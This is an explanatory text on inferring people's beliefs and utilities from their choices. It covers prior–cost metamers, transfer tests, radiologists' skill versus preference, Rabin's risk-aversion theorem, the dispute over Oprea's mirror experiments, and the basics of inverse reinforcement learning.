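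The urn test assumes that the woman trusts the experimenter's count and minds a sprinkler as much as rain. She might also exaggerate every probability, including ones she can count, and so take the umbrella at 30 blue balls even though her C/L is 0.5. A threshold of 30 therefore rules out a misreading specific to the forecast, but it doesn't prove that she treats probabilities correctly. If her threshold is 40, both explanations may be partly right, with a C/L of 0.4 and a habit of treating a 30% forecast as 40%.

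Sometimes the experimenter can remove a factor. The weak darts player who always aims at the triple 20 may do so just because she loves hitting it. To test this, a friend could offer her a choice between 60 points for a dart placed in the triple 20 by hand and 65 points without a dart. Her accuracy no longer matters, so if she takes the 60, she probably values the triple 20 for its own sake. Taking the 65 wouldn't rule out that she loves hitting it with her own throw. Showing her where her last 200 darts landed would test whether she overrates her accuracy, because it corrects her belief without changing the scores. Economists have similarly removed the risk from lotteries to see whether apparent risk aversion remains.

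### From a symptom to the next observation

Different failures tend to leave different traces in the data. The table lists some common ones and what to look at next.

| Symptom | Suspected assumption | Next observation |
|---|---|---|
| The inferred utilities change when the odds come from a different source | Beliefs | Use odds the person can check, such as an urn, or ask her what she thinks the chances are |
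| She chooses differently on occasions that look identical to the analyst | Noise | Repeat the choice, record what else varies, and see whether higher stakes make her more consistent |
| She passes over something that is better under every plausible utility function | Options considered | Find out what she knew was available, or point out the missed option and offer the choice again |
| Her choices stay the same when the stakes change | Decision rule | Change the cue she may be following, and leave the odds and stakes alone |
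| A function fitted to small outcomes mispredicts her choices about large ones, although she knows the odds | Form of the utility function | Vary one feature of the outcome at a time, and fit functions from a different family |

The symptoms overlap, so each row is only a place to start. Suppose the forecast is 30% on 40 mornings and the woman takes her umbrella on 20 of them. A softmax model would treat her as indifferent at 30% and attribute the variation to noise. Now suppose she took it on 18 of the 20 cold mornings and only 2 of the 20 warm ones. Then most of the apparent noise comes from a preference. She minds getting wet more in the cold, and the utility function left out temperature. If she took it on about 10 mornings of each kind, temperature isn't the explanation, though an unrecorded factor might be.

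Missing options can also look like noise. Suppose she sometimes goes out without an umbrella on an 80% forecast. If she had left it at the office the day before, she couldn't take it, so going without it is evidence about her memory rather than about how much she minds rain. An analyst who keeps those mornings in the data will overestimate how careless she is or underestimate how much she minds rain.

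To test for the rain-cloud rule, the app's designer could make the cloud appear at 40% instead of 30% while still showing the percentage. If the user's threshold moves to 40%, she was following the cloud. The analyst then couldn't infer C/L from her earlier threshold and would need a situation where she weighs getting wet against carrying an umbrella.

### Switching between pairs that call for the same behaviour

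Inverse decision theory usually assumes that a person combines separate beliefs and utilities. But someone could find the best behaviour by trial and error, keeping the responses that had worked well without ever learning how common each situation was or how the scoring worked. With enough practice, she would behave just like someone who had learned both.

To tell these two kinds of learner apart, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used different pairs of prior and cost function that have the same optimal behaviour. Such pairs, called prior–cost metamers, exist because priors and cost functions can offset each other. (In colour vision, metamers are lights that look the same but contain different mixtures of wavelengths.) People first learn one pair, and the experimenter then switches to the other.

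Someone who learned by trial and error has no reason to change, because her old responses are still the best ones. But someone who relies on internal models of the prior and the cost function has to relearn both, because both are now wrong. Unless the two errors cancel at every stage of relearning, her responses will drift away from the best ones and then come back.

The woman judging durations is an example, because her best answers are the same whether she is scored by squared error and expects a median of 1 second, or is scored by absolute error and expects a median of 1.083 seconds. An experimenter could train her on the first pair and then switch to the second, changing both the durations and the scoring. The table shows her estimate for a measurement of 1.5 seconds when the noise is 0.4 in log units.

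| What she has learned | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Old prior and old cost function | 1.27 s |
| New prior, but still the old cost function | 1.33 s |
| New cost function, but still the old prior | 1.22 s |
| New prior and new cost function | 1.27 s |

If she learns the new durations before the new scoring, her estimates will rise by about 4% and then fall back, whereas they will dip if she learns the scoring first. These shifts are small compared with the roughly 20% by which her estimates ordinarily vary from trial to trial, so an experimenter would want a pair of metamers that differ more. An experimenter who recorded her behaviour only before the switch and long after it would miss the effect.

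Sohn and Jazayeri ran two experiments of this kind, using tasks in which researchers had traditionally explained people's behaviour with Bayesian theory. One was an interval-timing task, and the other was a visuomotor rotation task, in which the cursor moves at an angle to the hand and people must correct for the difference. People's responses to the switch supported the Bayesian account in the timing task but not in the rotation task.

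The timing result is good evidence for separate internal models, because people had nothing to gain by changing their responses after the switch. A Bayesian learner's responses should shift in a direction the analyst can calculate from which model she updates first. An unfamiliar pattern of scores might prompt even a trial-and-error learner to experiment, but that should scatter her responses in both directions.

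The rotation result is harder to interpret. People may have learned by trial and error, or they may have updated the prior and the cost function, either at rates that kept their errors cancelling or too slowly for the change to show. Still, an analyst who fits a prior and a cost function to practised reaching shouldn't assume that people hold either. If people learned by trial and error, the fitted functions only summarise their habits, and new scoring rules wouldn't change their behaviour until they had practised again, even if the experimenter explained the rules.

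### Transfer to a new task

That last prediction can serve as a test by itself. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, point out that researchers usually test whether perception is Bayesian by comparing people's performance with the ideal. They consider this test necessary but weak, because a process that bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can still combine perceptual cues almost optimally. A simple one could store a response for each combination of cues and adjust it according to the reward that follows.

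Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) make the same point about newer evidence. People take prior information and uncertainty into account, as Bayesian models predict, but they could come close to optimal performance without Bayesian calculation. Maloney and Zhang (2010) describe statistical decision theory as a "mathematical toolbox", which leaves open whether the steps in the calculation match anything people do.

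Maloney and Mamassian therefore propose transfer tests. If people represent their beliefs and losses separately, they should be able to apply what they know about a familiar environment to a new task, or do a familiar task in a new environment, without learning from scratch.

Suppose a player has to touch a vertical strip 2 cm wide on a screen, quickly enough that her touches scatter with a standard deviation of 0.8 cm. To the left of the strip is a wide penalty area, and to the right is blank screen. With no penalty, she should aim at the middle. If touching the penalty area costs k times as much as hitting the strip earns, her best aim moves to the right by about

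(0.8² / 2) · ln(1 + k) centimetres.

That is 0.22 cm if the penalty equals the prize and 0.57 cm if it is five times as large. Suppose she has practised with the smaller penalty, and the experimenter then announces the larger one. If she knows her own scatter and combines it with the new scores, she should aim 0.57 cm to the right on her next attempt. If she has learned where to aim only by trial and error, she should start at 0.22 cm and move gradually to the right as she incurs the larger penalties.

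Maloney and Mamassian interpret some experiments on movement as tests of this kind. In experiments that Julia Trommershäuser, Maloney and Michael Landy published in 2003, people rapidly touched a target close to a penalty region. When the penalty changed, people changed their aim, with little sign of gradual learning. This supports decision theory better than good aim after long practice would, because trial and error needs time to work.

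A failed transfer test is less informative, because the person may not have understood the new rules, or may not have learned the old environment well enough to use that knowledge elsewhere. People can need many trials to learn how a stimulus varies, especially when learning two distributions at once. The experimenter should check that people have learned each part before asking them to combine the parts in a new way.

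Transfer can also expose two errors that cancelled out in the original fit. Suppose the analyst thinks the woman judging durations minimises absolute error and expects a median of 1.083 seconds, when she actually minimises squared error and expects a median of 1 second. The analyst's model fits her original judgements perfectly. The experimenter then trains her to expect a median of 1.5 seconds, and the analyst puts this prior into the model. The model's predictions will be about 4% too short, because an error in the prior no longer offsets the wrong loss function.

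### When skill looks like preference

Differences in ability can also look like differences in preference. Radiologists vary widely in how often they diagnose pneumonia, even among similar patients. Preferences could explain this, since one radiologist might worry more than another about missing a case. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, people often attribute such variation among experts to preferences, and this has led to calls for standardised decisions.

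David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu proposed in 2022 that radiologists differ in skill as well. They used records from the US Veterans Health Administration, covering more than 4 million potential cases of pneumonia according to SIEPR, Chan and Gentzkow's research institute at Stanford. X-rays went almost at random to the radiologists working at the same place and time, so the researchers could treat those radiologists as having seen similar patients. They compared how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia with how often each one missed it, identifying misses from patients who left without a diagnosis and received one soon afterwards.

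If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients should have missed fewer cases. In fact, they tended to miss more.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 patients in every 1,000 have pneumonia. Each X-ray gives the radiologist a noisy, normally distributed impression of how ill the patient is. The average impressions of ill and healthy patients are three standard deviations apart for a skilled radiologist and two for a less skilled one. Both think missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so both diagnose pneumonia once its probability reaches 10%.

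| Radiologist | Patients diagnosed per 1,000 | Cases missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, thinks a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm | 153 | 7 |
| Less skilled, thinks a miss is 9 times as bad | 227 | 16 |
| Skilled, thinks a miss is 33 times as bad | 227 | 3 |

The less skilled radiologist is unsure about more patients, and because misses are so bad, she diagnoses many of these patients. An analyst who sees only that she diagnoses 227 patients, and assumes that she is as skilled as her colleague, will infer that she thinks a miss is 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Her missed cases show the mistake, because she misses 16, while someone with those preferences and her colleague's skill would miss only 3.

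Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated that differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in radiologists' diagnosis rates. SIEPR reports that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Preferences could explain much of the remaining variation in diagnosis rates, so the study doesn't show that radiologists all want the same thing. But an analyst who attributed all the variation to preferences would have been badly wrong about many radiologists.

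The error would also matter for policy. Suppose a hospital told the less skilled radiologist in the example to diagnose only 153 patients per 1,000, as her colleague does. She would have to send home more of the patients she was unsure about, and would miss about 26 cases instead of 16. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that improving radiologists' skill would do more good than giving them all the same guideline.

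Some of their conclusions need stronger assumptions than others. If two radiologists see similar patients and one both diagnoses more and misses more, she must be less accurate, whatever their preferences. But to estimate how much radiologists mind each kind of error, the researchers assumed that radiologists know how skilled they are and set their thresholds accordingly. According to Microeconomic Insights, the findings suggest that radiologists regard a missed diagnosis as worse than treating a healthy patient, which leads the less skilled to diagnose more. A radiologist who overrates her skill might diagnose fewer patients than she should, and the analyst would then underestimate how much she minds missing a case. Researchers could help check whether radiologists know their skill by asking them how sure they are of each diagnosis and comparing their answers with what happens to the patients.

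### Where an inferred function comes from

Körding accepted replacing a faulty assumption with the newly inferred function only if researchers can understand and test how that function derives from properties of the world.

To meet this condition, researchers have to propose where the function came from, work out what shape that origin implies, and check the result against data not used in the fit. Held-out choices from the same experiment aren't enough, because a model with two offsetting errors will predict them as well as the correct model does.

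A prior would naturally come from how often things happen. Researchers could check the measured prior for visual speed against recordings of what people see in everyday life. The recordings would need to follow people's eye movements, because a moving eye changes how fast an image crosses the retina. Researchers should also decide in advance how close a match they expect. Otherwise they could keep changing which scenes they count until the frequencies agreed with the prior.

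This check is easier in the laboratory, because the experimenter knows which stimuli people saw. Niehues and colleagues found that most of their inferred priors matched the actual stimuli, which supports those priors. The match also gives some indirect support to the cost functions they inferred, since a badly wrong cost function would often have pushed the inferred prior away from the stimuli. This support is limited, because a small error in the cost function may move the prior too little for anyone to notice.

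The origin of a utility function is usually harder to find, because nobody can count how often an outcome is bad. Researchers might look for a physical effect that makes some outcomes worse. In the experiment on pushes to the hand, for example, people may have preferred longer pushes because these gave them more time to brace the arm. To make this explanation meet Körding's condition, researchers could study people who never choose between pushes, measuring how far each push moves the hand and how hard the muscles work to resist it. They could then calculate from these measurements which pushes should be worst, and compare the result with the choices in the original experiment.

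They could also give the two-second push the same abrupt start as the one-second push, with a rise of 200 milliseconds instead of 400. People should then stop preferring the longer push if bracing explains the preference, but keep choosing it if they really like longer pushes.

Some utility functions may never meet the condition, even if they are correct. The woman may hate getting wet for no reason that anyone could derive from the weather or the warmth of her clothes. An analyst can still test whether C/L stays the same when an urn replaces the forecast, and whether it predicts what she will pay for a taxi. Passing both tests would be good evidence that the function describes her, though it wouldn't explain why she has it.

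Körding's condition suits the behaviour he mostly wrote about. He argued that animals have always benefited from combining information well and moving efficiently, so we should expect the nervous system to do both almost optimally. He expected people to do worse at new kinds of decisions that they don't repeat often enough to learn from, and suggested that lotteries might be an example.

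## Risk aversion in choices between lotteries as a worked case

Someone offers a woman a bet on a fair coin. She gains $110 if it lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails. She turns it down, as many people do with bets like this, although it would earn her $5 on average. Economists have traditionally explained such refusals with a concave utility function for wealth, under which each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. On this account, the $110 she might gain is worth less to her than the $100 she might lose. The explanation fits her refusal and is plausible in general, because a dollar probably does matter less to a rich person than to a poor one.

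### What a refused coin toss implies

The problem appears when an analyst uses the same function to predict her choices about larger bets. Take exponential utility,

U(w) = −exp(−a · w),

where w is her wealth and a sets how averse to risk she is. Someone with this function treats a given bet the same way however rich she is. If she is only just willing to refuse the coin toss, the two sides of her decision balance, so

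½ · exp(100a) + ½ · exp(−110a) = 1,

and a is about 0.00091. She refuses a coin toss with a loss of L and a gain of G whenever

½ · exp(aL) + ½ · exp(−aG) > 1.

A larger gain shrinks the second term, but never below zero, so no gain can persuade her once exp(aL) reaches 2. That happens when L is ln 2 / a, or about $763.

| Possible loss | Smallest gain that would persuade her |
|---|---|
| $100 | $110 |
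| $200 | $245 |
| $400 | $635 |
| $600 | $1,420 |
| $750 | $4,130 |
| $800 | No gain is enough |

Almost nobody would turn down a coin toss that risked $800 for a chance of a billion dollars.

The economist Matthew Rabin proved that any concave utility function for wealth, not just the exponential one, leads to similar absurdities (Rabin 1997, *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, published in *Econometrica* in 2000). A simplified version of the argument needs only arithmetic.

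Suppose the woman would refuse the coin toss at any level of wealth. Then the next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100, so the next 110 dollars are worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much each as the last 100. Because her utility is concave, the top dollar of this $210 range is worth less than the average of the next 110, and the bottom dollar is worth more than the average of the last 100. So each time her wealth rises by $210, the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was.

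This compounds, so by the time she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth now. If a dollar today is worth 1 unit of utility, the next $210 is worth at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 191, and so on. The series adds up to 2,310 units, so no prize can be worth more than that. Losses compound in the other direction, and losing $1,680 lowers her utility by at least 2,401 units. She must therefore refuse any coin toss that could lose her $1,680, however large the prize. Rabin's tighter reasoning lowers that figure to $1,000.

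### Questioning the premises

The theorem assumes that the woman maximises expected utility, that her utility is concave and depends only on her final wealth, and that she would refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth.

In 2006, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano questioned the last assumption, that people refuse the bet however rich they are. Economists often describe attitudes to risk with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which for exponential utility is a · w. If a is 0.00091, the coefficient is 18 for someone with $20,000 and 273 for someone with $300,000, whereas most estimates are in single digits. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano therefore thought this assumption was the implausible part. Someone with a constant coefficient of 2 would refuse the bet only if she had less than $2,200 in total.

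The argument doesn't require watching one person refuse the same bet at every level of wealth, which nobody has done. Rabin gives the example of someone who refuses a coin toss for a $100 loss or a $105 gain whenever her wealth is below $350,000. If she has $340,000, she must also refuse to risk $4,000 for a gain of $635,670. If her coefficient of relative risk aversion is constant, even one refusal is enough. A woman with $100,000 who refuses the original coin toss must have a coefficient of about 91, and she would then refuse any coin toss that could lose her more than about $770. She could refuse the original toss and still accept larger risks only if her utility function bent sharply around her present wealth and straightened out on either side.

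James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied, also in 2006, that expected utility theory allows utility to depend on income, meaning what she gains or loses from the bet itself, rather than on final wealth. From her refusal we then learn only about the utilities of losing $100, breaking even and gaining $110, however rich she is. Refusals at different levels of wealth give no further information about her utility function, so Rabin's argument, which relies on combining them, doesn't apply.

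Defining utility over income instead of total wealth avoids the absurd predictions, but it means that a woman who starts with $1,000 and wins $100 has a different utility from one who starts with $1,200 and loses $100, although both end up with $1,100. The analyst also has to decide what counts as income. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, tested this approach by combining survey data on incomes in Paraguay with people's choices in an experiment with moderate stakes. Assuming people had to spend their winnings straight away, their average risk-aversion coefficient was an unremarkable 1.9 or so. Assuming they could save some of the money, as people usually can, it was in the thousands. The moderate figure therefore depends on people treating the bet as separate from the rest of their finances.

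### Other explanations of the same refusal

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, makes that separation explicit. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They are loss averse, so a loss counts for more than an equal gain. They also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

Either feature can explain the refused coin toss without any curvature. If losses count double, the possible gain has to be at least twice the possible loss. If a 50% chance of the better outcome counts as only 42%, the gain has to be at least 1.38 times the loss. Both ratios stay the same as the stakes grow, so neither explanation leads to Rabin's absurd refusals.

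| Explanation | Smallest gain that would make her risk $1,000 on a coin toss | A sure $100, or a coin toss for $210 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Concave utility of wealth, a = 0.00091 | No gain is enough | The sure $100 |
| Loss aversion, with losses counting double | $2,000 | The coin toss |
| Probability weighting, with 50% counting as 42% | $1,381 | The sure $100 |

The last column shows how to separate loss aversion from the other two by adding $100 to every outcome of the original bet. A loss-averse person who now sees only gains should take the coin toss, because it pays $105 on average. The test depends on her reference point, though. If she already thinks of the $100 as hers, winning nothing will feel like a loss and she may refuse.

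Rabin's problem can persist even without the expected-utility rule. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to general theories that drop the rule. This suggests that the reference point matters more than the rule for combining probabilities with utilities.

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed a different kind of explanation in 2021. In their model people want as much money as possible on average, but they perceive amounts of money imprecisely, much as they perceive durations. The noise is again constant in log units and the prior lognormal, so a person's estimate of an amount is proportional to

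exp(β · measurement),

where the measurement is in log units and β is the weight on it. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the noise has one of 0.2, β is 0.9. Doubling an amount then raises her estimate by a factor of only 1.87.

Now she chooses between a sure amount C and a chance p of winning X. She takes the lottery half the time when

X / C = (1/p)^(1/β).

With a 58% chance of winning, the prize X would have to be 1.72 times the certain amount C for her to choose the lottery if she perceived both amounts exactly. With β at 0.9, it has to be 1.83 times C. She looks averse to risk because she underestimates how much larger the prize is.

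Khaw, Li and Woodford gave 20 people hundreds of choices between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a larger one, and varied both amounts. People took the lottery more often as the ratio of the prize to the sure amount rose, but the change was gradual. The curves for different sure amounts nearly overlapped when plotted against this ratio, as the model predicts. People whose choices were noisier tended to be more averse to risk, which fits the idea that both come from imprecise perception. The model fitted the choices better than models that added random noise to a curved utility function.

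The average choices alone couldn't have shown this, because someone who perceives amounts exactly but has a utility of income of x^0.9 needs the same ratio of 1.83. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making the amounts harder to read. The chooser's aversion to risk should then increase if it comes from perception, and stay the same if it comes from her utility function.

The model also does not easily explain why people refuse Rabin's original bet. If the woman perceives losses as precisely as gains and expects them to be about as large, both estimates shrink in the same way, and she should accept more often than not whenever the gain is larger. With noise of 0.2, she would still refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 about 37% of the time, because she sometimes misjudges which amount is bigger. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of risk aversion,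 particularly as it costs her only $5 on average, and bidders in auctions also made many errors that cost them little. But a person who refuses nearly every time must have a reason other than such misjudgments.

### Lotteries with the risk removed

If people misjudge lotteries because they are hard to evaluate, they should make similar mistakes about equally complicated payments that involve no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box opened at random. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, a guaranteed $22.50.

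The main experiment had 184 online participants, who each valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. For most sets of boxes, they chose between the boxes and each amount in a rising list of sure amounts. The amount at which they switched showed how much they valued the boxes.

With the lotteries, people showed what psychologists call the fourfold pattern. They valued a small chance of a gain at more than its average payout and a large chance at less, and with losses they did the reverse. They also appeared loss averse, weighting losses 1.5 to nearly 2 times as heavily as gains.

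Across tasks, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. In one of the loss tasks, half the boxes took away $10 and the other half added a larger amount. When that larger amount was $14, the mirror paid $2 for sure, so anyone who turned it down for $0 gave up $2. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to deviate more with lotteries (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors.

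Oprea concluded that much of what economists call probability weighting and loss aversion consists of mistakes in valuing complicated things. Making the arithmetic easier changed little, so he suggested that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem properly. Among 113 students who had more training and five times the incentives, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

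If this is right, an analyst who fits prospect theory to someone's choices may describe those choices accurately and still learn little about what she wants. A financial adviser who used the fitted loss aversion to choose her investments would build her mistakes into the plan.

### The dispute over the mirrors

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued in a 2025 comment that the experiment had confused participants. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the 25% who made none, the median valuation of each mirror was at or near what it paid, while the median valuations of the lotteries followed prospect theory.

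About 21% of participants also made errors such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the figure was 12.4%.

Careless answers can look like the fourfold pattern. Suppose one person in five names a random amount between $0 and $25, and everyone else values the mirrors exactly. The average value of the mirror that pays $2.50 will be $4.50, and the average value of the one that pays $22.50 will be $20.50. People will seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, although nobody does either. The medians will still be $2.50 and $22.50. Someone who answers carelessly about mirrors will probably do the same with lotteries, so carelessness can also produce the correlation between the two. Wu (2025) noted this in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, when the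 four revised their comment.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the result depended on using medians. When he kept only people who made no comprehension errors but used averages, the patterns remained in both mirrors and lotteries, and so did the correlation. About three-quarters of all deviations went in the direction that prospect theory predicts. He had also designed the questions to teach people the rules, and error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half as people went through them. Only 10% of participants consistently answered as though the mirrors were lotteries.

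His point about training is reasonable, since one early mistake doesn't show that someone stayed confused. The averages are less convincing. If people picked amounts at random between $0 and $25, 90% of their answers about a 10% or 90% chance would err in the direction prospect theory predicts, as would 75% of their answers about a 25% or 75% chance. Careless answering would therefore produce lopsided errors, as would a systematic shortcut.

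Choices between two options avoid this problem because random answers pull the results towards 50%. Early experiments of this kind gave conflicting results. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found in 2023 that people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries, whereas Data Colada reports that Wu found large differences.

In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger series of experiments, with more than 4,000 people. In the basic task, a participant chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was $1 above the lottery's average payout in half the tasks and $1 below it in the rest, so someone who cared only about the average would choose the sure amount half the time. In the riskless version, the lottery was replaced with an option that paid its average for certain.

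| Version of the experiment | Chose the sure amount over a lottery | Chose the simple amount in the riskless version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants described the options after making all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| Participants described the options before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Close to Oprea's design | 78% | 60% |
| The same, with clearer instructions and a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
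| Close to Oprea's design, participants without comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

Small changes that helped people notice the absence of risk removed most of the apparent risk aversion from the riskless tasks but hardly affected the lotteries. In the main experiment, participants who described the options first mistook 12% of the riskless tasks for risky ones. They chose the simple amount in 71% of the tasks they mistook and in 53% of the other riskless tasks. Bernheim and colleagues concluded that people had mostly behaved similarly in the two settings because they confused one with the other.

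People who made no comprehension errors were also slightly more averse to risk in the lotteries than those who made errors. This counts against the idea that errors merely identify people who make little effort and take the same shortcuts everywhere. If that were so, people who made no errors should have been less averse.

The experiments involved no losses, so they can't show whether loss aversion in mirrors would disappear in the same way. Even after the reminder, people made the wrong choice in 27% of riskless tasks, although their errors no longer strongly favoured the simple amount. Many people clearly find such options hard to evaluate, but the evidence that this difficulty explains their ordinary aversion to risk is much weaker than it looked in 2024.

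### How the questions and the noise shape the estimate

Even if choices reflect preferences, the utility function an analyst infers can depend on the questions asked. Neil Stewart, Emina Canic and Timothy Mullett argued that fitted utility parameters depend on the set of choices and the assumed noise, so parameters estimated from one set of choices may not apply to another.

Suppose a woman cares only about average payouts but picks the worse option one time in ten, however much worse it is. An analyst repeatedly offers her a choice between a sure $100 and a lottery, with equal numbers of lotteries worth $90, $110 and $190 on average. The analyst assumes a softmax rule, under which larger mistakes are rarer, and estimates the average payout at which she is indifferent between the lottery and the $100. Her occasional refusals of the $190 lottery are hard to explain under this rule, so the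 best fit makes her look slightly averse to risk, with an indifference point of about $104. If the lotteries are worth $10, $90 and $110 instead, the best fit puts the point at about $96, and she seems to enjoy risk. Her preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more choices from either set wouldn't correct the error.

Drichoutis and Lusk (2014), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, found a similar problem with real choices. In their data, 84 Greek students each answered 20 questions. Ten offered a choice between a lottery that paid €2 or €1.60 and one that paid €3.85 or €0.10, with the chance of the higher prize in both rising from 10% to 100% over the ten questions. The other ten had prizes five times as large.

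They fitted expected utility and rank-dependent utility, which adds probability weighting. Both models used a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone neutral to risk and negative for someone who likes it. To score a model, they also fitted it to all the students but one, measured how well it predicted the remaining student's choices, and repeated this for every student. Scores closer to zero are better.

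| What the chance of choosing an option depends on | Coefficient, expected utility | Coefficient, rank-dependent utility | Score on students left out, expected utility | Score on students left out, rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two utilities (softmax) | 0.68 | 0.64 | −747.6 | −747.7 |
| That difference, relative to the range of utilities on offer | 0.60 | −0.02 | −729.0 | −715.8 |
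| Ratio of the two utilities | 0.60 | −0.50 | −759.8 | −707.1 |

Under expected utility, the students' choices implied moderate risk aversion whatever the assumption about noise. Once the model allowed for probability weighting, the same choices implied that the students disliked risk, were neutral towards it or liked it, depending on an assumption about noise that few readers would notice.

The moderate coefficients also depend on applying utility to the prizes alone. On that assumption, a student who was indifferent between the small lotteries at a 60% chance of the higher prize would have a coefficient of 0.41. If she had €20,000 and her utility depended on her total wealth, the same indifference would imply a coefficient of about 6,000, which is the problem Rabin described.

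Testing on students left out of the fit helped to detect overfitting, but whether probability weighting seemed worth including still depended on the assumption about noise. With softmax noise, adding probability weighting improved the log-likelihood on the original data from −738.1 to −737.3 but made predictions for the left-out students very slightly worse, because the extra parameter had only fitted quirks of the sample. With noise based on the ratio of utilities, probability weighting improved the predictions by more than 50 units.

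The best score, −705.6, went to a model in which about 32% of choices follow expected utility and the rest follow rank-dependent utility. This mixture also did better on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit to the original data with a penalty for each parameter. Rank-dependent utility with ratio noise did better on the Bayesian information criterion, which has a heavier penalty. The two models' scores on the left-out students differed by only 1.6 units over 1,680 choices. But the mixture has a coefficient of 0.41 for the expected-utility choices and one that Drichoutis and Lusk couldn't distinguish from zero for the rest, while the other model has a coefficient of −0.50 for every choice. An analyst therefore can't learn from predictive accuracy here whether these students like risk.

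Because the left-out students had answered the same 20 questions as everyone else, their choices test whether a model applies to new people, but not whether it applies to new lotteries. Stewart, Canic and Mullett expect fitted parameters to fail on new lotteries. To test that, an analyst would have to leave out some of the questions, preferably those with the most unusual prizes.

### Which assumptions are in doubt

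Each of these results casts doubt on a different part of the model that turned a refused bet into a concave utility function.

| Result | Assumption in doubt | Observation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rabin's theorem | Utility depends only on final wealth | Offer the same final amounts, once as gains and once as losses |
| Khaw, Li and Woodford's experiment | People perceive amounts exactly | Make the amounts easier or harder to read |
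| Similar choices about mirrors and lotteries | People work out what an option is worth before choosing | Repeat the loss tasks as simple choices, with people who can tell which ones involve risk |
| Estimates that change with the noise or the questions | The analyst has the right model of noise | Fit the model to one set of lotteries and predict choices from another |

The case against the first assumption is the strongest because it rests on a proof and on refusals that are easy to observe. An analyst can keep expected utility or keep utility as a function of final wealth, but can't plausibly use both to explain why people with ordinary savings refuse small bets. The evidence against the other assumptions comes from particular experiments, and the evidence from the mirrors has weakened as researchers have improved the design.

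## Using an inferred utility function in new situations

A commuter can get to work by a river route that takes 20 minutes or a town route that takes 30, and she always takes the river route. She may care only about travel time, or she may like the river. Both explanations fit her journeys equally well. Then roadworks make the river route take 45 minutes. She will switch to the town route if she cares only about time, but she will stay on the river route if she likes the river enough.

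Let b be the number of extra minutes she would accept to travel by the river. Her utility is b − 20 for the river route and −30 for the town route, so her old journeys show only that b is at least −10. During the roadworks she will stay on the river route only if b is at least 15. Another year of journeys with the old travel times wouldn't help, because she would make the same choices whether b was 0 or 20. As with doctors' decisions, choices between nearly equal options are the most informative. If she took the town route on a morning when the river route took 38 minutes, b would have to be below 8, and the analyst could predict that she would take the town route during the roadworks too.

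Suppose a navigation app sets b to 0 and sends her through town. If b is really 20, she loses the equivalent of 5 minutes a day. If the app sets b to 20 and it is really 0, she loses 15. If the roadworks had added only 5 minutes, the app would have given the right advice with either value.

Economists call a prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual. According to *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026), the analyst has to specify how behaviour will arise in the new situation and which quantity to predict. For instance, if the commuter hasn't heard about the roadworks, she will take the river route on the first morning whatever the value of b, so a prediction for that morning differs from one for the following week.

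### Sequences of decisions

Many choices also affect which choices a person will face later. Researchers usually describe such a sequence with a set of states, a set of actions and four further components:

- The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the utility of taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, for every state and action.
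- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as the same reward today.
- The policy gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action.

An optimal policy maximises the expected value of the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ · R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² · R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They showed that a reward function makes a given policy optimal if, in every state, the policy's action leads to at least as much discounted reward as any alternative. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, meets this condition because it makes all actions equally good. Many less trivial rewards usually meet it as well. Ng and Russell suggested choosing among them with rules of thumb, such as preferring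 a reward under which the observed actions are better than the alternatives by a wide margin, though the behaviour itself can't support that choice.

A softmax rule rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because someone with no preferences would choose every action equally often. Two other ambiguities remain, and they matter when circumstances change.

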